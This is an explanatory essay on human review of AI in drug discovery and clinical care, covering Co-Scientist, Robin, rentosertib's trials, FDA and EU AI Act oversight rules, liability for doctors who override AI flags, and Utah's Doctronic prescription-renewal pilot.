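Feedback from the first two chemists mainly made the predictor less overconfident, and the molecules were hardly any better than without it. Neither chemist knew DRD2 well, and both thought they were being asked which molecules they would prioritise. The researchers reworded the question for the third chemist, who judged the molecules by comparing them with known DRD2 drugs. This chemist's feedback led to a much better result, which could be due to the wording, the chemist's approach or both.

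The chemists also saw the predictor's estimate for each molecule and a picture of which parts of the molecule had influenced it. This may have led them to agree with predictions they were supposed to correct. A comparison group of chemists who judged the molecules without this information would have shown whether that happened.

### Drugs proposed by Co-Scientist and Robin

Some newer systems propose the hypothesis as well. In May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two of them, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the research organization FutureHouse. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that both teams say a scientist would always be in the loop. In their main drug experiments, people and AI divided the work like this:

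| | Co-Scientist | Robin |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Acute myeloid leukaemia | Dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness |
| Who proposed drugs | The AI, from 2,300 approved drugs | The AI, which also proposed the laboratory test |
| Who chose what to test first | Oncologists, who picked five of the top 30 | Researchers, who took the top five |
| Who ran the experiments | Researchers | Researchers |
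| Who interpreted the results | Researchers | The AI, with a human analysis as a check |

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) reports that three of the oncologists' five drugs worked against leukaemia cells. One of them, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial with heavily treated patients. Co-Scientist proposed it for patients who had not yet been treated, who might respond better, but the earlier trial shows that a drug that works against cells may still do little for patients.

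The team then asked the AI for drugs with no earlier evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three of its suggestions, and one, KIRA6, worked. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that one type of leukaemia cell was 18 times as sensitive to it as the non-leukaemia cells used for comparison. But two of the other three types were much less sensitive than the comparison cells, so a dose high enough to stop them would probably harm healthy cells first.

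*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI project that began with the idea of helping cells at the back of the eye clear away waste. The AI, also called Robin, suggested using fragments of light-sensing cells as the waste, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because they had them on hand. One of the first five candidate drugs worked. Robin then proposed more, and the best of the ten that the researchers tested was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug.

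Ripasudil increased the cells' uptake of beads 7.5-fold according to Robin's analysis, but only 1.75-fold according to a human analysis. Both figures favour the drug, so a reviewer who asked only whether it worked would have noticed nothing wrong. But the difference would matter a great deal to a company choosing between ripasudil and another drug. Ghareeb and colleagues note that analysts exclude different cells, which can change the conclusions.

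Researchers on the Robin project changed the test material, and the AI's data analysis relied heavily on prompts from experts, so *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) goes too far in calling the project's intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven". A 2026 update to the post says the team has since tested its approach in human retinal cells. FutureHouse's researchers accept that ripasudil needs more validation before anyone can consider it a treatment, according to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*.

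In what King calls a self-driving laboratory, the AI also runs the experiments and uses each result to choose the next one. Nobody has to approve each step, so the experiment is the only immediate check on the AI. King warns that such systems could automate error. If a laboratory measured the wrong thing, a faster machine would collect more misleading results.

### Following the ranking

Researchers may also trust an AI's ranking too much, though this concern rests on argument rather than experiments. AI that learns from published papers will tend to favour proteins and drugs that scientists have already written about. Watson's low ranking of DDX58 fits this pattern. So does Robin's first successful candidate, a compound that had already helped donated human eye cells clear waste in a published experiment. If researchers test only the top candidates, they will publish more papers about them,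 and the next ranking may favour them even more.

In MedCity News' *Watson for Drug Discovery may be down*, Christopher Gibson, then chief executive of the drug company Recursion, gave another reason to distrust such rankings: published results are hard to compare and reproduce. His company had just released a huge data set of its own, so he had an interest in this view. TNIK is a partial counterexample, because few researchers had explored proteins of its kind as targets for IPF. Insilico's software also used measurements from scarred tissue, so it depended less on what scientists had written.

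An experiment could test how much researchers defer to an AI's ranking. Two groups would receive the same 30 candidates with the same supporting evidence, one in the AI's order and the other in random order. If the first group chose many more of the AI's top-ranked candidates, the order must have influenced their choices.

### Rentosertib in patients

Rentosertib's first human trial tested its safety in 78 healthy volunteers. In the phase 2a trial that followed, 71 patients at 22 sites in China took a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. This trial also mainly tested safety, and side effects were about equally common in all four groups, as AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* mentions rare cases of liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium.

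The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 in those on placebo. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* notes that the gain exceeds 80 millilitres, roughly the smallest change that matters to patients.

This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients. If we assume that individual changes had a standard deviation of 200 millilitres, the plausible range for the 119-millilitre difference runs from 12 millilitres in favour of placebo to about 250 in favour of the drug. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether the drug slows the disease over years.

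Insilico decided to skip phase 2b, a larger trial that could have confirmed the effect and helped settle the dose, and go straight to phase 3 in China. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported the plan as the company prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong. In July 2026 Insilico announced the phase 3 trial, which will compare the drug with placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. If the phase 2a result was a fluke, many of these patients will spend a year on a drug that doesn't work. A wrong decision at this stage affects patients, as it does in the clinic, but these patients have agreed to take part in a test, and comparison with the placebo group will show whether the drug helps.

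So far, AI's clearest contribution to rentosertib has been to speed up the work before the trials. Getting from a target to a molecule ready for formal safety testing took about 18 months. After that, Insilico's chief executive told Proffitt, development moves at the same pace as it does for other companies' drugs.

### What success rates can't show

Insilico Medicine says it has nominated 31 drug candidates for development. Thirteen have permission to start human trials, eight are in phase 1 trials, and rentosertib is the first to reach phase 3. Many of the others are unfinished, so one in 13 is not the success rate. Suppose ten AI-designed drugs enter phase 2, and so far two have succeeded, three have failed and five are still in trials. The success rate among finished trials is 40%, but the final rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%.

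Companies also choose which drugs to test, which results to publicise and which drugs to describe as AI-designed. Many AI projects look for molecules that act on known targets. These drugs should fail less often in phase 2 than drugs with new targets, because earlier research has shown that the target matters in the disease. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, so a high success rate there could be due to better molecules, familiar targets or cautious companies.

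Even a perfectly measured success rate would not show what human review contributes, because experts choose among the AI's suggestions in both successful and failed projects. Rentosertib could fail even though Insilico's scientists had rejected many worse drugs, or it could succeed when the AI's first choice would have succeeded without them.

Measuring the effect of expert review by counting drug approvals would take an impractically large trial. Raising the share of candidates that eventually win approval from 10% to 15% would be a huge improvement for a drug company. If expert review did this, researchers would still need about 1,370 drug programmes, half of them without expert review, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

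### Testing the reviewer in the laboratory

A laboratory could run a much smaller comparison. The Co-Scientist team tested the five drugs that oncologists picked from the top 30, and three worked. If it had also tested five chosen at random from the other 25, it would have had some evidence on whether the oncologists chose better than chance. Testing the AI's own top five as well would have indicated whether the oncologists improved on its ranking.

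Five drugs per group are too few to answer either question, but laboratories could pool their results. If 60% of the experts' picks and 40% of the AI's worked, the laboratories would need about 95 drugs in each group, or 19 projects with five drugs per group. The people running the tests shouldn't know who chose which drug, because they might otherwise interpret borderline results in favour of their colleagues.

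The result of the comparison would depend on the choice of test. An oncologist might reject a drug because it could damage the heart, which a test on leukaemia cells would never reveal. If the drug killed the cells, the comparison would count her good decision as a mistake. The laboratories would therefore also have to test the drugs for toxicity, including those the experts rejected.

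## What regulators and courts expect of the reviewer

Drug regulators take little interest in who chose a molecule. The European Medicines Agency's *Reflection paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) treats AI in drug discovery as low-risk, because a bad choice mostly hurts the company. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug applications excludes discovery. Both agencies are much stricter when an AI's output forms part of the evidence about a drug, and they then want the model validated.

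A company might use AI to predict which trial participants can go home after a dose and which need monitoring in hospital. Under the FDA's draft guidance, the company has to define that use and show that the model is reliable enough for it. How much proof it needs depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. If a doctor assessed every participant independently, the decision would rely less on the model, but her signature wouldn't show that the predictions were right. In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency issued joint principles that also tie the amount of validation to the risk.

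Rules for software in the clinic depend far more on the person who uses it.

### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision support from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria that software must meet:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
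3. It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

Developers can sell exempt software without showing the FDA that it works, so the fourth criterion leaves doctors with much of the checking that the agency would otherwise do.

The thyroid tool fails the first criterion because the FDA counts locating or measuring a suspected nodule as image analysis. So it is a device, no matter how easily the endocrinologist can check it. Sepsis alarms are devices too, partly because a doctor who must act at once has no time for review. The National Law Review points out that "time-critical" could describe a lot of health care.

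To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language which patients the software is for, what information it uses, how it works and how well it did in testing. The software should also show the doctor what is missing from her patient's record. In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, based on the written report and the patient's record. It fails the criterion because the doctor can't tell which parts of the record it used, whether the training cases resembled her patients, or what drove the recommendation. It fails even though the decision isn't urgent and the developer used 100,000 cases from ten sites.

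This list is sensible, but disclosing these things doesn't show that doctors will catch errors. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test whether users can do the review. A description of the training data might help a hospital decide whether to buy the software, but it gives a doctor little help in judging whether a particular recommendation is wrong. In the income-guessing experiment by Behzad and colleagues, telling people the AI's overall accuracy didn't significantly change their scores.

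The current guidance also makes the reviewer's job a little more passive. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026, and issued a minor correction on January 29. Software that gives one specific answer still fails the third criterion, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The doctor then only has to approve one recommendation instead of comparing several.

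The FDA excludes urgent decisions partly because it expects automation bias to get worse when time is short. But a doctor with 25 patients to see and no emergency may not have time to read about a model's validation either. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that risk scores in emergency departments are often homemade and unregulated, and that chatbots in primary care are often general-purpose products that no regulator has assessed for medical use. In those cases, the doctor may be the first person outside the development team to look for mistakes.

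### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what the overseer must be able to do. The last column applies this list to the thyroid clinic.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | In the thyroid clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions | Know that it does badly on small nodules, and notice if it starts flagging more cysts |
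| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that she may be trusting a flag too much |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "highly suspicious" means a 20% or an 80% chance of cancer |
| 4(d) | Disregard, override or reverse the output | Sign the note instead of the biopsy order |
| 4(e) | Interrupt the system safely | Switch it off and carry on with the clinic |

Clause 4(d) is the easiest to satisfy because a developer only has to leave the final decision to the doctor. Clause 4(a) is much harder to satisfy. In the heart-sound experiment, clinicians mostly did not notice that the AI had failed completely. Clause 4(b) requires awareness, but awareness didn't stop the students in Skitka's flying experiment from following most of their aid's wrong instructions.

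In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe responsibility for automation bias as unevenly divided between the company that provides a system and the organization that uses it. The provider has to make awareness of the bias possible, but it doesn't control how many patients a hospital books into an afternoon. The duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so what they require will depend largely on how regulators interpret those words.

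For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for a diagnosis.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI do not bind medical devices yet. A regulation that the EU published on July 24, 2026 postponed them (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). According to the European Parliament, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that the later date applies to medical devices and that only machinery has left the high-risk regime.

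Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Commission may still limit these duties where a product's sector-specific law has equivalent requirements. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* points out that the EU's medical device law has no specific requirement for human oversight. Limiting the Article 14 oversight duties for medical devices would therefore be hard to justify.

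Patients also have a right under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to ask for a person to intervene if a decision about them is solely automated. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* argues that this person should probably intervene at the end, when she can still confirm or change the result. But the right doesn't apply if a human decision-maker was already involved, because the decision wasn't solely automated. The endocrinologist's patient therefore can't use it to demand a second review, even if the doctor accepted all of the AI's output without question.

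### The biopsy order or the note

To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below a reasonable standard and that this caused harm. The endocrinologist's choice can turn out in four ways:

| | The nodule is cancer | The nodule is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts the flag and orders a biopsy | The patient gets a correct diagnosis | The patient has a needless biopsy, but little to claim for unless it injures her |
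| She overrides the flag | The diagnosis is late, and the record shows that a tool gave a warning | The patient avoids a biopsy, and probably nobody learns that the doctor was right |

Suppose the reviewer believes that 100 flagged thyroid nodules are harmless, and she is right about 95 of them. If she overrides every flag, she spares 95 patients a biopsy, but the other five could sue her over a delayed diagnosis. If she orders all 100 biopsies, she faces almost no risk of being sued. Fear of liability therefore pushes her towards accepting the flags even though her judgement is very good. Most thyroid cancers grow slowly, so the five patients might struggle to prove that the delay harmed them, but she would probably still want to avoid a lawsuit.

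Few courts have ruled on how a doctor should respond to modern medical AI, so the best evidence comes from experiments with members of the public. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked US adults to judge an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 56% when no AI was used and 50% when the AI had also missed it. The AI's warning clearly counted against the radiologist, but the small benefit when the AI also missed the bleed could be due to chance.

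Participants were more lenient towards the radiologist in this case when they learned how often the AI's flags were false. A hospital that records its tool's false alarms could therefore give its doctors some protection when they override it.

In an earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults about doctors choosing a treatment with AI advice. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors lowered their risk of liability by accepting the advice. When it recommended unusual care, doctors got no similar protection from rejecting the advice and giving standard care. A doctor who correctly distrusts an unusual recommendation may therefore get little credit for it. Real jurors would hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with one another, which could change these results.

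When a patient sues, the developer, the hospital and the doctor may blame one another. The developer can say its instructions required a doctor to check every flag. The hospital can say it bought an authorized device and left clinical decisions to the doctor. The doctor can say she had no way to inspect the software and the hospital made her use it. If a court finds that all three behaved reasonably, the patient bears the cost. If it finds that only the doctor was careless, her employer or insurer will usually pay, and the developer has no financial reason to improve the tool unless its contract with the hospital gives it one.

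The law could make developers compensate patients more often. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states are due to apply from December 9, 2026, software counts as a product. Patients harmed by defective software will then be able to claim compensation from its maker without proving carelessness, although they will still have to prove the defect. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh, 2026) proposes going further by shifting liability from individual clinicians to organizations. It is unclear how well any arrangement serves patients, because *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* looked for studies of accountability or redress after an AI error and found none.

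### Whether the law should require a reviewer

Medical Protection (2025), which helps clinicians defend themselves against claims, gives the usual reasons for human sign-off: people bring judgement, context and accountability. It doubts how well this works, but the reasons are good. The endocrinologist may know, for example, that another hospital already sampled the same nodule and found nothing. A patient also can't give proper consent to a biopsy unless someone can explain why she needs it and what would happen if she waited. *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* adds that patients should be able to question and refuse an AI's recommendation, and that refusing means little without a reasonable alternative.

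The best argument for mandatory review is that nobody knows how often a new tool makes dangerous errors. A reviewer who catches only half of them still prevents half the harm, and the hospital can use her disagreements with the tool to find problems. The hospital can later drop a review that proves useless, but it can't undo the harm to patients from dropping one too soon.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that clinician review shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. This objection holds even if doctors are fairly good reviewers. A hypothetical tool makes 100 dangerous errors a year, half of which the developer could remove with more testing. If the developer skips the testing because a doctor will check everything, and the doctor catches 40 errors, 60 reach patients. With the testing and no doctor, 50 would reach patients, and with both, only 30 would if the doctor still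 caught 40% of the errors.

Abulibdeh calls human review symbolic reassurance, partly because a lone reviewer can't see some kinds of harm. If the thyroid tool misses more cancers in one ethnic group than in others, a doctor who sees one patient at a time will have trouble noticing the pattern.

These are strong reasons not to treat human review as proof that a tool is safe, but much weaker reasons to abolish it, particularly for a tool that has never been tested in a trial. A regulator could require a reviewer and still ask the developer for all the evidence it would want without one.

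### Four conditions for useful review

The commentary that Duke Health summarises, by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, sets four conditions for useful review. The rules cover some of them better than others:

| Condition | What the endocrinologist needs | FDA's exemption test | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | How often flags on similar nodules have been right | Plain-language account of the method, data and testing | Understanding of the system's limits and output |
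| Time | Long enough to look at the scan again | Excludes urgent decisions | Not mentioned |
| Authority | Freedom to reject a flag without a manager's approval | The software mustn't replace or direct her judgement | Power to disregard or reverse the output |
| Ability to intervene | A way to stop the biopsy, and to have a faulty tool switched off | Not covered beyond her own decision | Power to stop the system |

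The biggest obstacle to proper review is time. If re-examining the scan takes four minutes for each flagged nodule and the tool flags 15 in a day, proper review takes an hour. A hospital that doesn't free that hour in the reviewer's schedule has made her responsible for the review without giving her time to do it. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* uses "oversight asymmetry" for this mismatch between what someone must verify and what she realistically can.

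Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to plan for these conditions from the time they buy a system until they retire it. *From model failure to system harm* suggests that, before launch, hospitals test how staff respond to wrong or missing advice. After launch, they would link the AI's outputs to what staff did, how long patients waited and what happened to them. They would also decide in advance when to change the threshold for a flag or withdraw the tool.

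Some of the problems this would reveal aren't errors. Suppose a clinic can do 20 biopsies a week, and the thyroid tool raises weekly orders from 18 to 25. Every order might be defensible, but the queue grows by five patients a week. After 12 weeks, 60 people are waiting, and a new patient with an aggressive cancer waits three weeks longer than she would have before. The endocrinologist can't see this from her own decisions, but the hospital can see it immediately if someone counts the orders and compares them with the clinic's capacity.

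Central monitoring also allows a more reasonable division of responsibility. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the law professor Nicholson Price to give clinicians clear and limited roles, with training and continuing support. In the thyroid clinic, the developer could be responsible for the tool's accuracy and updates, and the hospital for checking that it works on local patients. The doctor would be responsible for what only she can know, such as the quality of the scan and what the patient wants.

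### Prescriptions without a doctor

In the longer term, Price wants regulators to evaluate AI as an independent tool that can work where there are few clinicians. Autonomous retinopathy screening already works without a specialist's review, and Utah is trying something similar with prescription renewals.

The state waived some of its licensing rules for the company Doctronic under a 12-month agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) covers 192 drugs and excludes controlled substances. The AI checks the patient's identity, looks up the prescription in a national database and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It can renew a prescription for up to 90 days, but it can't start or change one, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician. The agreement has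 a stage that Dinsmore's summary left out:

| Phase | What physicians review | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every decision for the first 250 patients | Before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
| 3 | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

If the AI made a dangerous decision for one patient in 200, physicians would have a 29% chance of seeing none in phase 1. By the end of phase 2, that chance would fall to about 0.2%, so the second phase is a much better test. The third phase is weak again. If five of 1,000 renewals in a month were dangerous, a 5% sample would include none of them about 77% of the time, and a 10% sample about 59%. These figures assume that the physicians recognize every dangerous decision they review.

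In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. They said they had learned of it only after it started. They argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who go without one can stay on an unsuitable drug for months or years. Doctronic's proposal says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Both may be right, since clinicians may often skip an assessment they should make. The fair comparison is with ordinary renewals in Utah, but neither side gives an error rate for those.

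The state refused. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that the program was already operating safely because a physician was still approving every renewal. This is the "brake" argument for human review, and the state accepted it as grounds for letting an unproven tool continue. The officials also invited the board to examine how often the AI and the physicians agreed.

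How often physicians agree with the AI is a poor measure of safety, as it was for Watson, especially if they see the AI's decision first. Doctronic's agreement lists this rate as a benchmark but doesn't set a figure that the AI must reach before the next phase. It requires the company to report any harm to patients it learns of, but a patient who gets worse on an old drug may never tell the company.

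The agreement is clearer about liability than anything the endocrinologist has to go on. Doctronic is fully responsible for monitoring its system, and harmed patients can still sue the company. The state won't discipline a doctor whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber, as long as she has no direct contact with the patient. Her name may therefore appear on a prescription that no doctor considered, though the state doesn't claim that she checked it.

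As of July 2026, physicians were still reviewing every Doctronic order, and the company expected to move to full automation soon (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have proposed formal licences for medical AI. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told the Associated Press that an AI prescriber should have to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who go through years of training and testing. By October, Utah's experiment had grown to four companies, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

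The FDA could claim authority over these products, because its guidance treats software that makes recommendations directly to patients as a device. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot. If it stays out, the decision to let the AI prescribe without advance review will rest with Utah officials and depend largely on data the company collects about itself.
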